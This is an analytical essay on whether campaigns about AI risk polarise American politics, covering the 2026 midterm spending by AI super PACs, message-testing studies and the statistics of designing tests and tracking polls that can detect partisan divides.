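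Gun control shows how much an organised opponent can change a policy debate. Until the late 1970s, Americans mostly argued about gun control as a matter of crime and public safety. At a 1977 convention in Cincinnati, National Rifle Association members replaced leaders focused on hunting and marksmanship with others committed to defending the right to bear arms. Gun policy became a question of identity, and the states later moved in opposite directions, some letting people carry guns without a permit and others letting courts remove guns from people judged dangerous. Supporters of both parties still agree on some restrictions, such as keeping guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders.

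The change inside the association came before the wider party divide, so a similar change in how opponents of AI bills describe themselves could be an early warning. They might stop presenting themselves as critics of a badly drafted bill and start presenting themselves as defenders of people's freedom. But AI companies have customers rather than members, and nobody has yet built an identity around using a chatbot comparable to that of gun owners, who already had clubs, a hobby and a constitutional amendment to defend.

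The ozone layer is a hopeful precedent because it shows that early commercial opposition doesn't guarantee a party divide later. Scientists warned in the 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons, chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer. Manufacturers resisted at first, but the Reagan administration negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the Senate approved it unanimously.

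Agreement was easier in the ozone case for two reasons that don't apply to AI. Scientists could measure the hole over Antarctica, whereas warnings about catastrophic AI mostly concern systems that don't exist yet or harms that haven't happened. Manufacturers could also develop and sell substitutes for the banned chemicals, but a company competing to build the most capable model has no substitute for capability. If AI were following the same pattern, the first sign would be large developers supporting binding rules that burden them, and legislators from both parties sponsoring those rules.

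### When some activists go further than others

Protesters who block roads or damage property can attract attention that a moderate campaign can't and put pressure on institutions, but they can also make people dislike the cause. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when it used such extreme tactics. They saw the tactics as immoral, felt less connection to the movement and identified with it less.

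The damage does not necessarily spread to the whole movement. Sociologists call the more extreme groups a *radical flank*, and Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* defines their effects as the harm or benefit they bring to the reputation and effectiveness of more moderate groups. What counts as radical depends on the audience, and a call to pause AI development might look moderate compared with sabotage but radical compared with a request for audits.

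Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested these effects in two experiments with 2,772 people. In the first experiment, participants read about one animal rights group and then about a second, moderate one. Some read that the first group held peaceful marches. Others read that it blocked traffic and poured blood and entrails on streets and meat lorries, and that some of its activists advocated violence. The description of the moderate group was the same for everyone.

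In the first experiment, extreme tactics reduced support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99 and raised support for the moderate group by about a quarter as much, from 5.01 to 5.25. In the second, on the climate movement, support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2 on a wider scale. People saw the moderate group as less radical by contrast and identified with it more. In the first experiment, these effects didn't depend on participants' party. A radical agenda with peaceful tactics had little effect on support for the moderates.

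That should reassure campaigners a little, but the study's design made participants more likely to contrast the two groups. They read about both groups, each identified by name, within minutes, and Simpson and colleagues note that people might merge the two in their minds if more time passed. They also warn that opponents can deliberately tie moderates to radicals, which could cancel or even reverse the benefit. An early sign would be opponents responding to a safety group by talking about another group's protest.

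The attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in 2026 is a harder case than either experiment. When an individual commits the violence, the public has no second organisation to compare with the moderate one, so opponents have more room to blame everyone who warns about extinction. The label "doomer", which critics use for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, makes this easier because it covers a professor who wants safety tests, an activist who wants to halt development and a person who turns to violence. A campaign could check whether the blame is spreading by asking the same people about the attack, a named safety group and a particular safety law. If people think badly only of the attack, the campaign hasn't suffered. If support for the law fell mainly among one party's supporters, that would mean the attack had become a party cue.

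### The Senate vote of July 2025

For most of 2025, American politicians did not divide simply along party lines over AI regulation. President Trump's spending and tax bill originally contained a ten-year moratorium on state laws regulating AI. States that passed such laws would have lost access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report that attorneys general and state legislators from both parties publicly opposed the moratorium, as did 17 Republican governors. In July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

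The researchers' own poll from that April fits the vote. Majorities in both parties supported strict regulation (66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, a 12-point gap) and believed that AI would threaten the future of humanity (60% and 53%, a 7-point gap). Party had no significant effect on opinion about regulation after the researchers controlled for characteristics such as age, education and ideology, but this result is weaker than it sounds because ideology and party overlap heavily.

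The 99–1 vote overstates the agreement among politicians. Senators could vote to remove the moratorium because of extinction risk, child safety or states' right to make their own laws, and once the moratorium was sure to fail, its supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it. Republicans soon returned to the subject. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) describes contacts between the White House and Representative Jay Obernolte about a federal framework, and a large bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn whose title refers to eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos". *Pre-emption*, the overriding of state laws by federal law, became one of the main disputes between the groups that spent money on AI in the 2026 elections.

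### Leading the Future, Public First and Alex Bores

The industry's best-funded political network, Leading the Future, launched the following month, in August 2025. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reports that it started with more than $100 million. It is a network of *super PACs*, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must name their donors and may not coordinate with candidates. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its two leaders had advised the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and the other ran a consulting firm, Targeted Victory. Both had held senior roles at Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily to defeat politicians sceptical of crypto. Meta launched a separate super PAC in California to support candidates of either party who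 opposed AI regulation.

An industry that faces regulation will often pay for friendlier legislators, whatever its critics are warning about. The crypto industry did this through Fairshake, although nobody was campaigning about extinction risk from crypto. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) likewise compares the AI industry with oil and pharmaceutical companies. It traces the AI industry's heavy political spending back to late 2024, when companies gave millions to the incoming Trump administration. The center, which wants tighter limits on money in politics, counts more than $180 million from AI donors to super PACs and other political groups before the midterms. That total includes both OpenAI and Anthropic donors, so it doesn't measure opposition to safety rules.

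Those who wanted regulation also organised. Public First, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, supports candidates who favour stricter oversight. Scripps News reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, and that Leading the Future had raised $125 million. Each side was mobilising against the other, and AI companies or their executives were paying for much of both efforts.

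Alex Bores, the legislator behind New York's AI law, became the test case when he ran in a Democratic primary for a seat in Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him through an arm that supports Democrats, and Public First spent $15 million on his behalf. He lost even though his side spent nearly twice as much, so the race is poor evidence that money decided it. It is also poor evidence of a fight between the parties, because every candidate was a Democrat.

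The contest brought more people into the argument. According to a syndicated report on the elections in NDTV Profit, Bores's defeat mobilised safety advocates, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Guardrails Alliance, a third group, had launched in June with the stated purpose of countering industry super PACs.

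Threatened interests usually spend money before public opinion changes, so the early evidence is in a new group's donors and the candidates it supports. A network that backs friendly legislators in both parties is trying to prevent regulation and may not want the parties to divide. The first sign of a partisan strategy would be money moving towards one party's candidates regardless of their records on AI. The evidence here is mixed, because Leading the Future backed both Democrats and Republicans, while some of its donors gave mainly to Republicans elsewhere. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts contributions by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, at $116 million and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million. Voters who heard about those donations could easily have concluded that the AI industry sided with Republicans,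 even though the super PAC supported candidates from both parties.

### The president and the midterms

President Trump's support for the industry, including his remarks against guardrails in September 2026, gave Republicans a clear cue, which they followed only in part. Axios (2026) reported in May that 44% of Republicans had become more positive about AI over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats, and suggested that Trump's embrace of AI might be reassuring some of his supporters. POLITICO's *Poll* (2026) found Trump voters more optimistic about AI than Kamala Harris voters, but still sceptical of letting the industry develop without government safeguards. Dean Ball, lead author of the administration's AI plan, told POLITICO that Republican voters were mostly not persuaded that having no regulation was best.

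Democrats then won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of their success to anger over data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Miller and colleagues describe candidates in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who campaigned on that unease and won. After the election, leading Democrats promised to take on "AI billionaires".

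The two networks had very different records:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million, as NDTV Profit reports | More than $63 million, by the group's own count |
| Winners among congressional candidates backed | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled at the time | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

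On these figures, Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First won 59%. The percentages are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. A group that supported 40 certain winners and lost seven out of eight close races would also have won 85%. *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, a Daily Caller News Foundation article that draws on reporting by WIRED, says the network lost most of its competitive races.

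*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network's largest general-election spending was on Darline Graham, the Republican senator in South Carolina. NDTV Profit puts that spending at more than $4.1 million, and Miller and colleagues count $4.8 million from two linked committees. Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Carson took her defeat as proof that supporting data centres doesn't help a candidate, but he runs a rival network, and Republicans were losing across the country that night. *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* (UA.News), relaying TechCrunch's reporting, notes that several Republicans backed by Public First's affiliate lost too. If Republicans on both sides of the AI argument lost, the national swing against their party explains the defeats better than their positions on AI do.

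Both networks had pulled back from most general elections. Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, where it thought money did more to make candidates known and shape their approach to AI. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes industry groups changing tactics as voters in both parties turned against them. Both networks also spent little compared with others that year, such as Fairshake, which spent $166 million, and Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million.

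Winning candidates didn't always share their backers' views. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. One of its main Democratic beneficiaries, Ben McAdams of Utah, called for federal guardrails. On the other side, Public First helped elect Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on evaluating AI systems for nuclear risks. Voters still get mixed cues from a party when its governors and representatives disagree this openly.

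### How much of this came from warnings about risk

Little of the change among voters can be traced to campaigns about catastrophic risk. Opposition to data centres has local causes such as energy costs, and 43 cities voted to restrict them. In the Annenberg survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and 21% supported them. That anger could have arisen without any campaign about extinction, but such a campaign can benefit from it or suffer from being associated with it.

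Jobs are a more likely source of a party divide than warnings about catastrophe. Among working people in the same survey, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worried about losing their job or hours to AI, a gap of 18 points. In the April 2025 poll, the gap on whether AI threatens humanity's future was 7 points in the same direction, which would barely exceed the margin of error with 500 respondents in each party. The gaps aren't strictly comparable because the surveys differ in date, wording and sample. But if warnings about catastrophe were driving the parties apart, we would expect the largest gap to be on catastrophe.

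There is stronger evidence that risk campaigning affected political spending. New York's AI law made Bores a target, safety advocates financed his defence, and his defeat brought in more opponents of the industry. But commercial interest might have produced much the same network without any warnings about extinction, as it did for crypto. The warnings may have changed whom the network targeted and helped create a well-funded side that wanted more regulation.

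The president's position is harder to separate from the industry's. Companies had been seeking his favour since the 2024 election, and he had his own reasons for backing them, including competition with China. If he had taken up AI safety instead, the same warnings might have reached Republican voters with his endorsement. Polls cannot measure what would have happened then, so any estimate of how much of the divide campaigners caused would be a guess.

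Campaigners' arguments can still become identified with one party later. In his victory speech, the Georgia Democrat Jon Ossoff attacked technology executives who build bunkers while warning that their own products could cause human extinction. He turned a safety argument into an attack on billionaires, which suits the AI Populists better than the AI Safety camp. This can hurt campaigners who want legislation more than it hurts their opponents, because a federal bill has to pass both houses and survive a possible veto, while opponents only have to block it at one stage. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate.

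## Testing a message before it is released

A federal AI law would need votes from both parties, so a campaign that wants one should find out how its warning affects each party's supporters before paying to broadcast it. A message test can show this, but detecting a difference in the warning's effect between the parties takes about four times as many people as detecting whether it works at all. Most published tests of AI warnings were too small to detect such a difference, or were designed to find the message people liked best.

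### The procedure, in order

The survey should ask which party people support and how likely they think an AI catastrophe is before it shows them the warning, because the warning could change their answers. If it annoyed some Republicans so much that they started calling themselves independents, the remaining Republicans would look friendlier to the campaign than Republicans really are, and the backfire would not show up in the results. But people like to seem consistent, so if they are asked about AI immediately before the warning, they may repeat the same answer two minutes later. It is better to ask a few days before, or to use answers that the survey company already has.

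A computer then randomly assigns people within each party to see the warning or not, so that both groups have the same mix of parties. Those who don't see it, the control group, read something of similar length on an unrelated subject. A campaign choosing between two warnings still needs a control group. If Republican support is 5 points higher after the first warning than after the second, the first may have raised support by 1 point and the second lowered it by 4, or both may have lowered it.

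Campaigners often skip the control group and ask people whether they have changed their minds. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risk. Afterwards, 79% said they had become more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. These figures are weak evidence because people are bad at judging how much a message has changed their views, as the death-penalty experiments showed.

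Asking the same question before and after a message is better, but it doesn't solve the problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard talk, where the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject changed their estimates less. An audience that starts at 50% is very different from the general public. Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the arguments and how much from a wish to please the speaker.

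*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment on whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions. The researchers also gave one group a set of "Doomsday" articles about severe risks to society, to check that a single reading session could produce a detectable shift. A campaign can do the same by including one message that it is confident will move people. If even that message has no visible effect, finding no backfire from the others is weak evidence that they don't cause it.

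After the message, the survey should separately measure belief in the risk, support for a particular law, willingness to act and feelings towards the messenger. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found in its first round of US research that people supported six policies, including a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. A campaign that measured only belief might spend its money frightening people who already agreed with its bill.

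A signature is better evidence of willingness to act than a promise to sign. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied why AI has not become strongly polarising in the United States, Germany and Italy, and counted signatures on Change.org petitions as well as asking for opinions. But signing takes little effort, so it doesn't show that someone would attend a meeting or change their vote.

The messenger can matter as much as the argument. Engagious tested the argument that people should worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. These ratings don't show whether the argument made conservatives less worried. To find out, a campaign could show several groups the same text, attributed to a different person for each group, such as a technology executive, a retired general or a local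 pastor, and compare each group's worry with the control group's.

Before collecting any data, the campaign should write down which subgroups it will examine and how much harm it will accept. For example, it could decide to release a warning only if the test rules out a fall of more than 3 points in Republican support for the law. Suppose the estimated effect among Republicans is +1 point. With 1,570 Republicans in each group, the 95% range runs from −2.5 to +4.5, so the warning passes. With 250 in each group, the range is −7.8 to +9.8, so the warning fails because a fall of more than 3 points is still possible. If the rule were "no statistically significant backfire", the warning would pass both tests, and the campaign could improve its chances of a pass by running a smaller test.

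The campaign should then survey the same people again after a week or two. At least half of a typical effect fades within ten days, and feelings about the messenger may last longer or fade faster than belief in the message. The campaign should also check who did not return. If Republicans irritated by the message skip the second survey more often than Republicans in the control group, the later results will make the message look better than it is.

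Finally, the campaign should test the warning alongside an opponent's reply. This takes four groups, which see the warning, the reply, both or neither. Suppose that support for a law is 50% among people who saw neither, 56% among those who saw only the warning, 46% among those who saw only the reply, and 47% among those who saw both. The warning then adds 6 points on its own but only 1 point alongside the reply. Without the group that saw only the reply, the campaign would compare 47% with 50% and conclude that its warning had reduced support by 3 points.

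A campaign should test its message against a reply as persuasive as the one its opponents will use, since they test their messages too. *Persuasion with Precision* (2026), by the consultancy Teneo, used a randomised survey of 2,004 adults to study how to win the argument for AI in Britain. A modest promise of shorter waiting times and better frontline care in the National Health Service did better than dramatic visions of transformation, across age groups and political divides. A campaign that tests its warning only against such visions may be unprepared for an advertisement about hospital appointments. It should also test a version of the reply from a party leader, since signalling a party's position can change the result.

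### How many people it takes

A test's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means that if the effect is as large as they expect, four tests in five will give a statistically significant result. This requires an effect of about 2.8 standard errors. An estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 5% level, and the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold for four estimates in five to pass it.

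Suppose *N* people take part, half see the warning, and about half of each group supports the law. The share of supporters in each group has a variance of 0.25/(*N*/2), so the standard error of the difference between the groups is 1/√*N*. To detect an average effect of 5 percentage points, the campaign needs 2.8/√*N* to equal 0.05, so *N* = (2.8/0.05)², or about 3,100 people.

To compare the parties, the campaign has to estimate the effect separately among Democrats and Republicans, each from half the sample, and then subtract one estimate from the other. Using half the sample and subtracting both add error, so the standard error doubles to 2/√*N*. Detecting a 5-point difference between the two effects requires a sample of (5.6/0.05)², or about 12,500. Detecting a 2.5-point difference requires four times as many people, about 50,000.

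| People in the test | Smallest average effect it can reliably detect | Smallest difference between the parties' effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.9 points | 17.7 points |
| 3,100 | 5 points | 10 points |
| 12,500 | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 50,000 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

Coppock estimates that a typical effect is about 5 points. If a warning moved Democrats by 6 points and Republicans by 4, the campaign would need to test the warning on nearly 80,000 people to detect the difference. Few campaigns could afford that, and most could accept a 2-point difference when both parties are moving toward their position.

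Backfire in one party is easier to detect than a difference in how the two parties respond. To detect a 5-point fall among Republicans, the campaign needs to survey about 3,100 Republicans and show half of them the warning, however many Democrats it surveys. A campaign with a limited budget should therefore interview extra people from the party it most fears losing.

The figures in the table also assume that everyone belongs to one of two equally large parties. In the YouGov poll that counted independents separately, Democrats and Republicans together made up only 61% of respondents. At that rate, a campaign would have to interview about 20,600 people to get 12,500 partisans.

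Asking people's views before they see the warning reduces the sample needed. If their earlier answers predict their later ones well, the researcher can subtract out much of the variation between people that is unrelated to the warning. The required sample is multiplied by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between the two answers. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves it, from 12,500 to 6,400.

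The follow-up survey needs more people than the first because the effect to be detected is smaller. If a 5-point effect has shrunk to 2.5 points, the campaign needs 12,500 people to detect the average effect alone, before allowing for dropouts. A follow-up of 3,100 people could still detect a large reversal.

Testing a message costs little by the standards of political advertising. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, sought money for AI message tests through Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. It budgeted $13,175 for about 1,600 participants, or roughly $8 each. At that price, a test with 12,500 people would cost about $100,000, less than 1% of what Public First spent on the Bores primary.

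A cheaper option is to test messages without people. Safe to Say's *Who builds this — and why* describes a messaging service for groups that want AI regulation. The service uses an AI model to simulate how 17 types of policymaker, journalist and voter would react. This may help a writer spot a clumsy phrase. But a simulated Republican can only react as the model predicts Republicans will, so its reactions aren't independent evidence of how real Republicans respond. Running more simulated interviews would reduce random error but wouldn't correct any mistakes in the model's picture of Republicans.

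### False alarms from small groups

A campaign that checks its test results separately for older people, parents, churchgoers, rural voters and many other groups can find a backfire that is only chance. Suppose a warning has no effect on anybody and the campaign checks 20 separate groups. Each has a 5% chance of producing a statistically significant result by accident, so the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The chance of at least one apparent backfire is 40%. Real subgroups overlap, which changes the exact figures but does not remove the risk of false results.

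A false alarm will also look serious, because with 250 Republicans in each group, only an estimated effect of about 9 points or more counts as significant. If the warning actually lowered their support by 2 points, any test that detected the fall would make it look more than four times as large. The campaign might then abandon a useful message over a small loss of support.

One remedy is to require stronger evidence for each group. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%, but the campaign then needs almost twice as many people to detect the same effect. Without them, it is more likely to miss a real backfire, which is the worse mistake for a campaign about to spend millions on a message.

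*Partial pooling* deals with the problem differently. It pulls each group's estimate towards the average for everyone, and pulls hardest on the estimates that contain most noise:

adjusted effect = average effect + *w* × (group's own effect − average effect)

The weight *w* is *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²), where *s* is the standard error of the group's estimate and *t* is how much the true effects typically vary between groups. Suppose the average effect is +4 points, *t* is 2, and the estimate for Republicans over 65 is −6 with a standard error of 5. The weight is 4/29, or 0.14, and the adjusted effect is +2.6, so the apparent backfire was mostly noise. If the same −6 came from a much larger group with a standard error of 1, the weight would be 0.8 and the adjusted effect −4, so a backfire with strong evidence behind it would still show up after the adjustment.

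Partial pooling requires researchers to estimate *t* from the differences between groups, which is almost impossible with only two parties. It also pulls the estimate for a small group towards the average, even when that group really does react badly. It is therefore most useful when a campaign examines many groups out of curiosity. For the party comparison, it is better to recruit enough people from each party and report each party's result without adjusting it.

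### When people rate or rank messages

Two of the best-known studies of AI messages asked people to judge the messages themselves. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and people picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff.

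Messages about jobs came first, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put them fourth. To explain this, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate an unprecedented danger to their own lives. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI.

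MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages, so they can't call every one excellent. But it measures only relative appeal, and one theme has to finish last. The ranking would look the same whether all six themes raised support for regulation by between 4 and 10 points or all six lowered it. There was no control group, so the study can't show that a warning about extinction backfired, or even that it failed to persuade.

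With only three messages per theme, the effect of a theme is also hard to separate from the effect of the wording. One message, about somebody whose AI therapist made them doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health. People chose the other mental health messages as best and worst about equally often.

Trippenbach and colleagues describe a party result for only one theme, weapons of mass destruction, which appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An attack with such a weapon would easily meet California's legal definition of a catastrophic risk. The study is therefore evidence against leading with extinction, but weaker evidence about catastrophic risk in general. For a campaign that needs more Republican support, the weapons theme may be the study's most interesting result, though its overall score was modest.

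The other study used dial testing, in which people move a slider as they listen. Diffusion's *UK Compass* reports a YouGov survey of 2,911 British adults in November and December 2025. Everyone heard recordings of five policy messages in random order and used the slider to rate how persuasive each was, from 0 to 100. The slider started at 50, and people had to move it at least once every two seconds. They also gave each message a considered rating afterwards.

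A dial is useful for finding which sentence in a message works. In a message about copyright, the average rating rose by 11.6 points within eight seconds when the speaker called the use of artists' work "robbery". The message on long-term risk, which asked for safeguards to keep AI under human control, had no similar jump. It was the weakest of the five messages on the dial, at 53.9 after ten seconds and 66.1 at the end.

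A low score is harder to interpret. During a message about workers, some groups' ratings fell below 50 when the speaker described corporations replacing British workers. Diffusion interprets this as dislike of the corporations' plans, and so a sign that the message was working. It interprets the low scores for long-term risk as a lack of engagement. But listeners might also turn the dial down because they dislike the thought of losing control of AI, and it's impossible to tell from the dial alone which reaction they had.

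The messages ranked differently in the considered ratings. A message about innovation and growth, which had started best on the dial, came last at 67.1, so the long-term message must have overtaken it once people had time to think. Diffusion says the innovation message was also the one that divided voters by party. Conservatives rated it 71.5, Labour voters 69.1 and Greens 59.3.

The margin of error for that difference depends on how many supporters each party had in the sample. About 410 people remembered voting Conservative in 2024, about 915 Labour and about 165 Green. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error is about 2.9 points between Conservatives and Labour, and about 4.5 between Conservatives and Greens. The 2.4-point difference between Conservatives and Labour could therefore be chance, but the 12.2-point difference between Conservatives and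 Greens almost certainly isn't.

Even that larger difference doesn't show that the message moved the two parties apart. Greens may have disliked a pro-industry argument without changing their views. Every participant heard all five messages, so there was no comparison group.

### The randomised tests

In March 2026, Social Change Lab ran its British test, a preregistered trial that randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On an index of these responses, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The essay *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the main results and urges AI safety campaigners to start with more familiar harms.

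The top score is exactly 100, so the index probably scores each harm relative to the highest-scoring one, in which case extinction's 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. How much the messages contributed to that depends on how many would have signed without reading anything.

The extinction theme did badly in both the American and the British study, although they used different methods. The order of the other themes was less stable. Jobs came first in the American study, which had no environmental theme, but well behind environmental harms in the British one. Events in the news can also affect the results. According to the essay, anger about child safety surged in participants' comments during the week when a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, peaked. A campaign that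 tests a message in such a week should test it again later.

In its survey, Diffusion randomly assigned people to one of three versions of an argument about AI regulation: a neutral one, one about Britain's dependence on American technology, and one about competition with China. The version about American technology raised support for regulation by 10 points with "no measurable backlash", while the one about China raised it by 2 points. With about 925 people in each group, the 2-point rise could be due to chance, but the 10-point rise is too large for that.

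The claim about backlash is much weaker. Only about 136 people in each group had voted Conservative. A test of that size can reliably detect only a fall in Conservative support of about 17 points or more, so it could easily have missed a backfire of 5 or even 10 points.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a different objection, raised by critics of the 2023 pause letter, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Their experiments, summarised in the essay on extinction as a first sentence, involved 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms.

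This is good news for campaigners who want to avoid conflict with researchers working on present harms. If a quarter of participants read about extinction and another quarter formed the comparison group, the experiments could reliably have detected an average fall of about 4 points in concern about present harms. They don't show whether legislators or journalists, who have limited time, would neglect one problem for the other. A rise in average concern also doesn't show that concern rose by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans.

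The table estimates the smallest difference between two parties' responses that each study could have detected with 80% power. The estimates assume that the whole sample divides equally between the two parties and that the outcome is a yes-or-no question to which about half of people answer yes. The MaxDiff study had no control group, so its row shows what an experiment with a control group and the same number of people could have detected.

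| Study | Group sizes used | Smallest detectable party difference |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 people, if half had seen a warning and half had not | 17 points |
| Social Change Lab | About 433 in each group, if the trial kept the eight planned conditions | 19 points |
| Diffusion, framing experiment | About 925 in each of three groups | 13 points |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 1,350 Americans in each group, if half the sample was American and there were four groups | 11 points |

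These estimates are optimistic, especially for Britain, where no two parties account for the whole electorate. If two parties each had a quarter of Social Change Lab's participants, the smallest detectable difference would be about 27 points. Even the smallest figure in the table is twice a typical message's entire effect. If one of these studies reports no party divide, or doesn't mention one, a campaign has therefore learned very little about whether its warning would create one.

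Several of the researchers also have a stake in the result. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and a co-author works for Blue State, a campaign agency. Their conclusion supports the kind of campaign these organisations run. But they also want governments to guard against catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to make warnings about it look weak.

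In its funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab promised to advise at least two large AI advocacy organisations. Its founder had worked with Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, and its funders included the Climate Emergency Fund. These ties are a reason for caution when environmental harms come top, although preregistering the trial left less room to choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Diffusion's survey web page, *UK AI Compass*, lists the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, as a partner, and the full report urges funders to pay for more campaigning. Teneo had the opposite interest, since it set out to win the argument for AI.

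### Weak messages and divisive messages

These studies mostly looked for what would make people act. A message that excites a campaign's existing supporters may divide the parties sharply, which a message that moves hardly anyone can't do. Suppose a warning about extinction raises petition signing by 1 point in both parties, and a warning about jobs raises it by 12 points among Democrats and 4 among Republicans. The jobs warning mobilises far more people but also widens the partisan gap.

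In Diffusion's survey, the message about long-term risk was the weakest on the dial, and the one that divided voters was about innovation. A message about jobs, the theme that won the MaxDiff study, may similarly divide voters in the United States, because the parties already seem to differ more over losing work to AI than over whether it threatens humanity. Such a message wouldn't necessarily widen that gap, because Republicans start out less worried and have more room to move. But a campaign that picks the theme with the highest mobilisation score without checking each party's results could easily pick the one most likely to turn AI into a Democratic issue.

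How much mobilisation and division matter also depends on the campaign. A group trying to fill a town hall in a Democratic city may care only about turnout. One seeking Republican votes in the Senate might prefer a message with half the effect if it works equally well in both parties, and the weapons theme would be an obvious candidate. Testing jobs, weapons and extinction messages against a control group would take about 25,000 people to detect a 5-point difference between the parties in each message's effect. At Social Change Lab's budgeted price, the test would cost about $200,000.

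## Designing a tracking poll that can detect polarisation

A message test shows how people react to one warning over a few days. To find out whether Democrats and Republicans are moving apart over a year, a campaign needs a *tracking poll*, which repeats the same questions by the same method. The measured gap can change even if nobody changes their mind, for example because the pollster reworded a question or some worried people stopped calling themselves Republicans. A campaign that can't rule out these causes may drop a good message or miss real damage.

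### Choosing the groups

Party matters most to a campaign that needs votes from both sides. The pollster must decide how to classify independents, most of whom lean towards a party. Counting these leaners as party members makes the groups larger, but leaners are less committed. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28% of Republican-leaning voters weren't sure whom to support for Congress, compared with 15% of all Republicans and leaners. The poll should record leaners separately, even if the headline figures combine them with party members, because they may be the first to drift away.

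A party's average can also hide which groups within the party are shifting. Pew Research Center found that between 2023 and 2026 concern about AI rose by 18 points among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. For a campaign courting moderate Republicans, that is much better news than a fall across the whole party. But estimates for smaller groups are noisier. With 250 liberal Democrats and 250 conservative Republicans in each poll, the margin of error on a change in the gap between them is about 12 points, compared with about 9 for whole parties of 500 each.

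The poll should also record how worried people already are, whether they trust technology companies, and how much they use AI. Prior concern and trust matter because backfire is most likely among doubters who distrust the messenger. Use matters because heavy users are much less pessimistic about AI than non-users. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer 2026 survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to affect the country badly, compared with 29% of heavy users.

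The pollster should assign people to these groups at their first interview and keep them there. Between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, the number of heavy users fell from 546 to 483 and the number of non-users rose from 195 to 253, although most respondents were the same people. The "heavy users" in the two surveys are therefore partly different people. Trust also changes over time. Axios reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

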